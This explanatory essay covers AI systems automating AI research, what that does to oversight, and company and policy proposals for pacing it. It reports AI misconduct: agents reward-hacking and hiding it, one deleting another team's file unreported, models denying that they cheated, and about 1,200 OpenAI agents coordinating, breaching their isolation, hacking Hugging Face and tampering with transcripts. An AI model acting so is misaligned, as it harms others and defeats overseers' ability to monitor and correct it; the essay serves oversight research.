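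Anthropic made the earliest of the prominent company forecasts. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view, according to Redwood Research. Anthropic gave no separate date for automating AI research, but such systems could presumably do most of it. In August 2026, shortly before the forecast period began, Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the company's research work.

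OpenAI has set goals rather than made forecasts. By its own measurements, it met the first goal, an AI research intern, on time. The next is a more capable AI researcher, planned for March 2028. A goal shows what a company is trying to do and is weaker evidence than a forecast.

Benjamin Todd has since made a forecast by extending the index of Claude's role in research that appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In his forecast, from a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

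Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The date its share reaches half depends on the shape of the curve through those points. A straight line reaches half in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies often follow, would have reached half in October 2026 and would reach 90% early in 2027. Half a year of data is too little to show which is right. Both projections also assume that the last tasks are like the first, but the last one Claude takes over will probably be choosing what to study.

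The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models how automation feeds back into research. Todd reported that in the spring of 2026, under the median assumptions of the group's co-founder Daniel Kokotajlo, the model put a takeoff about two years after a 1.2-fold speed-up in progress, or around the spring of 2028. The group shortened its forecasts dramatically after METR's assessment, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, also by Mowshowitz (2026). Its milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 at a little under half and presents this as a disagreement with the group, which implies that the group thinks it more likely than not.

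Other forecasts moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that very rapid progress could come very soon and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He also thinks many should have changed their minds months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same about their own pace.

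### What forecasters expect afterwards

Most of these forecasters expect progress to speed up further once AI systems can do the research. In the AI Futures Project's terms, a superhuman AI researcher would soon build a system that outperforms top experts at all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects this to take little time because the first system would immediately start building the second. Cotra describes the same process without a clear starting point. In the simplest extrapolation, this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

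Cotra calls that extrapolation naive. It requires a loop gain above one, but the current gain is perhaps 0.4 based on METR's figures, so the gain would have to more than double as AI takes over the remaining work.

Many people also expect acceleration because they think a model that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks will manage several months without much more training, so that time horizons eventually shoot up. The reader who corrected Todd on the index once held this view but gave it up. The reader wrote that a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone still can't run a million-line project over several years. If AI systems are similar, each further step towards running research would take new training, and progress after automation would be steadier than in the shortest forecasts. Many of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 also expected that coming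 up with good ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

Todd's article from the spring forecasts that if the trends of recent years continue without accelerating, they will probably lead to something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years. An acceleration would shorten this to one or two years. In Todd's estimate, feedback therefore changes the timeline by about two years, which is less than one might expect from how heated the disagreement about it is.

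Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. At the time, the best model could do this for tasks of about five hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very imprecise, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra then called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

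Those misses are a reason to take the earlier dates seriously, but they concern how well models do on tasks with clear answers. Nobody has measured research judgment for long enough to have a comparable record of forecasts about it. The dates also assume that companies go as fast as they can. Mowshowitz expects later dates if laboratories or governments decide to limit the pace.

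## What oversight can rely on as people do less of the research

Whichever forecast proves right, the people who oversee AI development will know less about how each new model was built. Oversight means finding out what AI systems are doing and being able to correct or stop them. Today it relies on four conditions that hold mainly because people still do part of the research: a flaw in one model mostly stays in that model, somebody reads the important work, there is time to test a model before it helps build another, and people design the safeguards.

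### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

The AI Security Institute points out that as AI does more of the research, each generation of models shapes the next one more. A flaw could therefore carry over from one model to later ones. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour their developers didn't intend) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood.

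This argument has two premises: flaws can reach the next model, and nobody removes them in between. The most surprising evidence that flaws can reach the next model is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student often came to like owls too. Reading the training data would not have revealed the trait, because nothing in it was about owls.

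Cloud and colleagues studied a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed the owl preference through ten steps. Each student was a fresh copy of the same small Qwen model, trained on numbers the previous model had produced. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls every time. The first generation of students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

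The trait was also harder to detect than these percentages suggest. All the students had trained with a standard instruction at the start of each conversation. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements inside the network still showed a clear trace of the preference. When the researchers took the internal difference between a tenth-generation model and the untrained model and added it to the untrained model, that model mentioned owls in about a fifth of its answers, even without the instruction. A test of behaviour in the wrong setting could therefore miss a trait that is still there.

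The fading is fairly reassuring when the trait is a flaw. Vo and colleagues also cite a study by Roe and others in which seven traits faded or held steady over repeated training, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. So far, there is better evidence that traits persist than that they grow. But traits that developers want to keep, such as honesty, could fade too, so overseers can't assume that a well-behaved model will produce a well-behaved successor.

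### Why 0.99 to the power of 50 is only an illustration

Small risks could add up over many generations of models. If each model has a 99% chance of producing a successor without introducing a serious flaw, the chance that 50 successive generations avoid one is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of a serious flaw somewhere in the sequence.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely if a laboratory uses similar training methods and tests each time. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the method produces flaws throughout and a 99% chance that it always works. The chance of 50 sound generations is then 99%, not 60%. Dependence can also make things worse if a flawed model is more likely than a sound one to introduce further flaws.

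It also assumes that nobody corrects a flaw. If each generation instead has a 10% chance of losing a flaw it would have inherited, the chance that the 50th model is flawed falls from 40% to 9%. With a 50% chance of correction, it falls to 2%. The risk therefore depends heavily on the rate of correction, but a flaw that shows up only in some settings, as the owl preference did, will be harder to correct.

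The same figure can describe how well a trait survives, with 99% of its strength remaining after each step, but the owl experiment doesn't support a constant rate there either. The first step removed almost half of the visible preference. Later steps removed less and less, as average retention rose from 86% per step in the earlier generations to 93% in the later ones. The internal trace faded even more slowly. If its pattern continued, 45% would remain after a hundred generations, whereas a constant retention of 98.5% from the tenth generation onwards would leave about 15%. Vo and colleagues can't tell from ten generations whether the trait would eventually disappear.

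### How much hidden inheritance matters

The main objection is that these experiments don't resemble the way companies build frontier models. Vo and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on this method, and in its experiments the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. Another group also found the effect reliably only with LoRA, but sees that as a clue to how the effect works. Cloud and colleagues had observed it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's method.

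Traits also transfer most consistently when teacher and student come from the same base model. A new pretraining run generally starts from random weights, which would protect many successors. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

Flaws may also change form as they pass from one model to another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for the original trait alone could miss it.

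Researchers are working on detection and prevention, which is a reason not to assume a correction rate of zero. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to look for traits that nobody has identified in advance, by training copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and checking for a change that all the copies share. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines training that penalises a student model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because filtering data by its content may not be enough.

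Flaws can probably pass between models in more important ways than subliminal learning. AI systems also write training code, practice tasks and scoring programs, and mistakes in these can affect a successor whatever weights it starts from. If an agent builds a practice task that a model can pass by cheating, the successor may learn to cheat, and the habit may spread. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Reviewers could find a faulty practice task if they inspected it, unlike a hidden preference.

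### When AI systems check AI systems

The average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. These figures come from ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister. If researchers spent all their time reading the agents' work, they would have had two hours to review each hour of it in January and would have about ten minutes now. Their other work leaves them even less time for review.

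People can't read everything, so AI systems have to do much of the checking. This weakens oversight if the checkers share the faults of the systems they check or notice a problem and do nothing about it.

Agents cheat, though how often varies greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its "reward hacking" test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

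| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both reported handing much of their research to their own models, made the seven models that cheated least. Even a low rate of cheating produces many cases at their scale. At Fable 5.2's rate, about 1,200 of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research agents would cheat if each did one task. This is only a rough estimate, because agents may cheat more or less often on a laboratory's own tasks than on Gray Swan's.

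Asking AI agents whether they cheated isn't a dependable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

An AI reviewer can help if it makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. Suppose agents cheat in 4% of tasks and a reviewer catches half of the cases, so cheating goes unnoticed in 2% of tasks. A second reviewer that also catches half, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would cut this to 1%. If the second reviewer is a copy that misses the same cases, the figure stays at 2%, however many copies the company adds.

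An incident in July 2026 showed that overseers can't assume that agents will stay separate either. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, OpenAI had assigned cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 internal agents that were meant to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work, which are among the first things an investigator would read.

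### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Checking can fail even when agents have no bad intentions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient.

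No program could meet both goals. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so the program had to catch 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, catching that many would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed safety much more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable ones.

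Greater capability doesn't always widen the gap. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A safety test of a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave, and so is a test of the team on a different task. This matters because large laboratories do much of their work with groups of agents.

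Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, so they found fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Together these differences statistically explained 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap for the news recommender, so there must be other causes too.

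Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most effective change was to give the team written safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought most teams close to the level of single agents. The experiments used only Claude models, and the tasks were designed to force a choice between safety and another goal, so the size of the effect in ordinary research is unknown.

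These results support a more hopeful view of AI review, since the failures seem to depend partly on how a company organises its agents. Anthropic's automated reviewer can also find bugs that skilled engineers missed, and it can read every change. AI review can probably replace a good deal of human reading where mistakes have clear symptoms. But overseers need some evidence that the checker makes different mistakes from the worker and will act on what it finds.

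### Less time before a model builds the next

Faster research makes all of this more urgent because testing takes time. Suppose a thorough examination of a model takes six weeks. That is about an eighth of the time between generations if a new one arrives every year, and almost half if one arrives every three months. If one arrives every month, the next model is out before the examination is finished.

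Agents can speed up much of the work of testing, but not all of it. A company can run a thousand short tests at once. But to find out how a model behaves during a month-long project, someone has to let it work for a month or assume that it would behave the same way in a shorter test. Judgment also takes time. METR's examination of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, and if the company had been working at twice its old pace, it would have made what used to be 22 weeks of progress in that time.

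A test before public release may also come too late. Companies use new models internally first, so a model can influence its successor before any customer sees it. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training. In such a case, even a test run as soon as training ends comes after early versions of the model have influenced the finished one.

Problems can spread even faster between agents working together. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put 100 agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Several agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a fix. But these checks depended on the organisers reading the reports in time, and they read them only after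 the rest of the contest had collapsed, within about half an hour of the discovery.

Even if new generations of models arrive at the same pace as now, each may bring a bigger jump in ability. Ord warns that with larger jumps, society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive. Tests designed for the previous model would also be less suitable for the new one, and better tests take time to develop.

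The length of training runs provides some protection. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that frontier runs can take three months or more, which gives overseers a minimum period in which to examine the previous model. This works only if that model isn't already designing the next run, and companies can also improve one model repeatedly without starting over. A company could wait for the results of the examination before letting a model do research, but it would have to choose to do so, and the faster research moves, the more progress it would give up by waiting.

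### Safeguards that AI systems develop

If people can't keep up with the research, they probably can't develop all the safeguards for it either. Anthropic has already let AI agents do safety research in its weak-to-strong experiment, which studied how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisor. Future overseers may depend on methods that AI systems invented.

This would be good news if safety research sped up as much as capability research. The same agents can do both, and capable AI systems might solve problems that people have failed to solve. Anthropic suggests that sufficiently aligned models might find new solutions to the alignment problem, or be wise enough to stop development if they can't. But that depends on the models already being well aligned, which the safeguards are meant to ensure.

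Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, which includes technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand and respond. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the balance depends on the field. In mostly digital areas such as cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

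AI safety research is mostly digital, so physical delays matter less. Its speed depends more on how much of the work agents can do without human judgment. Suppose people must do 5% of the work in capability research but 20% in safety research, and agents do the rest 100 times as fast as people did. By Amdahl's law, capability research speeds up 16.8 times and safety research only 4.8 times. To keep the old balance between the two, the company would have to put about three and a half times as many people and agents on safety as before. Automation would free many capability researchers for other work, so the company might be able to do this, but it would have to choose to.

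The human share could well be larger in safety research, because it is often harder to tell whether the work has succeeded. Anyone can time a program that an agent says it has made faster, but there may be no comparable check when an agent says that a model will behave well in untested situations. Agents did so well on the weak-to-strong problem partly because it had a clear score, and even there people had to catch cheating.

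Dependence also affects the rate at which a laboratory corrects inherited flaws. A flaw in the model does not have to make an outside check less likely to find it. If the model wrote the check, however, the flaw might make the check worse, and the most flawed models would be the least likely to be corrected. Safety research by AI therefore helps most when people, or systems with a different history, can test the result without relying on the model that produced it.

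Safety research will go fastest on measurable problems, so its overall pace depends partly on how many agents and people companies assign to the others. Too little data has been published to say whether safety research is keeping up at any laboratory. Counting safety papers or agent hours wouldn't show this, since both could rise quickly while the problems without a clear score remained unsolved.

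### What changes only under full automation

Most of these difficulties arise well before AI systems can do all the research. The table compares a laboratory where people still choose problems and judge results with one that needs no human work.

| Condition for oversight | People still choose and judge | No human work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws stay in one model | Already doubtful, but people can examine what each model passes on | A flaw could pass through many generations before anyone outside the chain looks |
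| Somebody reads the important work | People read a small part and AI systems read the rest | People read only what the company chooses to show them |
| There is time to test | Less than before, but human decisions still slow each round | Only computing, training time and deliberate delays slow it |
| People can judge the safeguards | They can reject results they don't understand | They may have to accept safeguards they can't evaluate |

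Today's laboratories therefore already face the problems of inheritance, overloaded reviewers and shorter testing times, and they already have AI systems working on safeguards. Unless research is fully automated, it will still sometimes have to wait for a person.

People's ability to judge the research may decline before that point. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. An engineer who no longer writes code gets less practice at seeing why code fails. One employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If a laboratory hands over its research and later finds that its AI reviewers are unreliable, it may not be able to return to human review quickly, because its staff would first have to learn how the systems work.

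## Thresholds, pauses and rules for AI that builds AI

A laboratory that can't easily go back to human review has to decide in advance when it will slow down or add safeguards. It could tie the decision to the share of research that AI systems do, to a measured acceleration in progress, or to full automation. These triggers can be far apart in time. A rule that applied once AI wrote half of a company's code would have taken effect at Anthropic by May 2026, while a rule that applied only after full automation would still not be in effect.

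### When each trigger takes effect

| Trigger | How early | How to measure it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | Usually first | Company records of code, tasks and decisions | The share can be high while progress is no faster |
| Measured acceleration | Once AI has changed the pace | Test scores over time, compared with an earlier period | Noise and disputed causes can hide it for months |
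| Full automation | Last | Trials in which AI works without researchers | The pace may have multiplied long before |

AI's share of the work is the easiest to track, but the result depends on how that share is defined. By Anthropic's own index for August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work and did at least a large part in about 90% of it, so the company would have crossed a 50% threshold under the second definition but not the first. A company could also stay under such a limit by naming people as leaders of projects that agents run in practice.

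Acceleration is closer to the actual danger, which is that people run out of time to test and understand new models, but it takes a while to detect. Suppose an index of capability rises by one point a month at the old pace and two at the new one, and each model's score could be off by three points. After two months the two paces differ by only two points, so a single new model's score can't reliably show which one is right. After six months they differ by six points, which is enough to tell them apart, but by then the company has been moving at double speed the whole time.

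Full automation is the hardest to establish, because testing Cotra's definition directly would require a company to dismiss its technical staff, which no company will do. Companies would have to rely on trials with small projects or on the opinion of those staff.

The triggers would work better together. If the AI share rises, a company could be required to let outsiders measure its acceleration. If they find acceleration, longer testing could be required before anyone has to decide whether people are still needed.

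### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. In 2025 it had separate thresholds for AI that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher and for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. It defined dramatic acceleration as a year in which effective training compute grew as much as in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. But Genewein and colleagues put recent growth at about 10-fold a year, and two years of growth at that rate would be only 100-fold.

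Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a relative threshold instead. According to Cotra, who described this version as the latest in November, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's work on research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

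A threshold based on the "fastest sustained rate" could be much harder to meet than it sounds. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months. If reasoning models doubled Anthropic's pace for the last eight of those months, progress at 1.9 times the 19-month average would be only about 1.35 times the fastest earlier rate. Whether Anthropic has met its threshold could then depend on whether eight months count as "sustained".

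OpenAI's threshold for its most serious category is higher. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model counted as "High" for self-improvement if its effect was equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to that. "Critical" meant fully automated AI research. Signs of it would be a superhuman research agent, or several months in which each new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

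The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had levels for both acceleration and automation. One covered AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. The other covered AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Either company may have changed its wording since 2025, when AI agents did much less of the research.

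If AI causes all of an acceleration, it accounts for half of progress when the pace doubles and 80% when the pace increases fivefold. Anthropic's threshold is therefore close to the point where AI becomes the main driver of progress, while OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would come well after that point.

All three policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the company can move it at short notice, though frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast.

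### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR, one of its reviewers, agreed with the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which could be dangerous too.

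By August the argument was about acceleration itself. Anthropic estimated it at less than a factor of two in its public report and only just under two in the private version. According to Brinsa, the company thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

At the start of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its review, published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought they could plausibly have crossed the threshold already, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A day later, Cotra wrote that on her reading of METR's findings, Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic announced in an amended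 filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Because expected progress counts towards the threshold, Anthropic could concede that it had met it without conceding that its August figure was wrong. But the same rule weakens the August report, because a company whose central estimate is just below two, and whose models keep getting better at research, would normally expect to pass two soon. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which is a partial defence, but readers of the public report couldn't weigh that defence because they didn't have the estimate.

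About three months passed between the August report and the November announcement. A company moving at twice its old pace makes six months' worth of progress in that time. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, any oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

An exact threshold of two is also hard to apply when the evidence is as uncertain as METR's. A threshold set as a probability would be better. Anthropic could promise stricter measures once it sees, for example, a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled. The private estimate from August would probably have triggered those measures.

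### A speed limit on the retraining loop

Some of the pressure for rules beyond company policies came from AI companies' own employees. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a particular slowdown, which presumably made the letter easier to sign, but the letter leaves open who would use the tools and when.

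In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments to help set the pace, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

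The sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research.

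Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait applies only to using models that advance the frontier for research that aims to make future models more capable. Anthropic can therefore use a new model for safety research from the first day, two weeks before it can use the model for capabilities research.

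The wait slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model arrives every 91 days and makes research 20% faster than the last one did. With a 14-day wait, the laboratory loses the extra speed for 14 of those days, and its average pace falls by less than 3%. With a 60-day wait, it falls by about 11%.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but such waits would generally have a small effect because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk,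 whereas the 126-day delay would provide about a third of a year.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if each wait stopped all research, the six would total only 84 days.

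A fixed wait would matter more if generations became short. Even if training took no time, a laboratory that waited 14 days after each model could complete only about 26 generations a year, and one that waited 60 days could complete six. If each generation made research 10% more productive, productivity would rise about 12-fold in a year in the first laboratory and less than twofold in the second. Neither could complete infinitely many generations in a finite time, which by Ord's theorem rules out a vertical asymptote.

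This protection works only if improvement requires newly trained models. Agents could keep rewriting their tools during the wait, and a company could update an existing model in steps too small to count as advancing the frontier. Early versions of a model could also contribute to research before its training ends, as those of GPT-5.3-Codex did at OpenAI. A law would need to define when training is finished, which so far has been left to the company.

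### The delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

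The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Part of the reason may be that research on smaller models continues during the delay. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 13% in six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use better algorithms than one that started in November. Other companies also continue their training.

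This estimate shows that a delay at one company is a poor way to give the rest of the world more time. The delay could still be worthwhile, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that would give a less careful group the same model.

Investors don't seem to have expected either measure to cost Anthropic much. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price is weak evidence.

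### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that a leading company wants rules that suit it and burden its competitors. It has some force against mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, which a company of Anthropic's size can easily afford and a newcomer might not. A law based on what Anthropic already does would also require few changes from the company.

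The charge fits the waiting period less well. A company without a frontier model would not have to wait, and the company with the best model would lose the most by waiting. Amodei also rejects two protections that one might expect an established company to want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but his overall objection is the opposite of Sacks's. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for building superintelligence.

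A stricter rule would forbid the leading laboratory from using its top model for frontier research until a rival caught up or the laboratory built a better model. This would remove part of the reward for being ahead, because the laboratory couldn't use its lead in models to widen its lead in research. Each new model would start contributing to that research one step late.

The rule would be hard to apply because the leading companies' models are close in capability and different tests can rank different models first, so the companies would argue over which of them it covered. A company might also avoid publishing the scores that would identify it as the leader. The rule would have a limited effect in any case, for the same reason as the waiting period. If the leader had to do its research with a model four months behind its best one, the handicap would be modest at today's pace of improvement.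 Competitors would lose nothing and might well overtake it.

### A pause that others can verify

Anthropic argued in its June essay that any restriction on one company moves the lead to another unless the others accept it too. One laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic expects this would change who is ahead without producing the wider deliberation that a pause is for. The company says it would probably slow down or stop temporarily if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

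A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would need to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Detecting a violation is a lower standard than verifying compliance, but even detection would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses have many ordinary purposes. Whoever cheated could also take the lead in AI. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build.

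A pause that covered only large training runs would also let research continue. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a company that resumed after six months could train with algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient. It would then recover some of the lost progress at once, in a bigger jump than overseers were used to. Pausing research too would avoid this, but inspectors would find thousands of small experiments much harder to recognise than one large run.

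Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose large benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. The first reason counts against a pause that China doesn't join, but counts little against a verified one. But a conditional promise commits a company to little while nobody can verify anything, so the sincerity of Anthropic's offer depends partly on how much it does to develop the means of verification. The company has said it will work on this with others.

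OpenAI has suggested a more gradual approach. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve.

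Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1. Pretraining loss would be a convenient basis for a limit because it is a single number that researchers can use to forecast a model's strength. Such a limit would also slow a company according to how capable its models are, regardless of how much of the work AI had done.

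However, loss does not measure what models learn during reinforcement learning, which is where they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay at the agreed limit and still turn the same pretrained model into a much better researcher. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text and in the same units, since they divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for its drawbacks.

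### Keeping people in research by design

Weston and Foerster's proposal for "co-improvement" would change what companies build rather than how fast they build it. Developers would train and test models for their ability to do research with people, from choosing ideas to interpreting experiments, instead of trying to replace researchers. If this worked, a person would still understand each step, and no outside authority would have to decide when to slow down.

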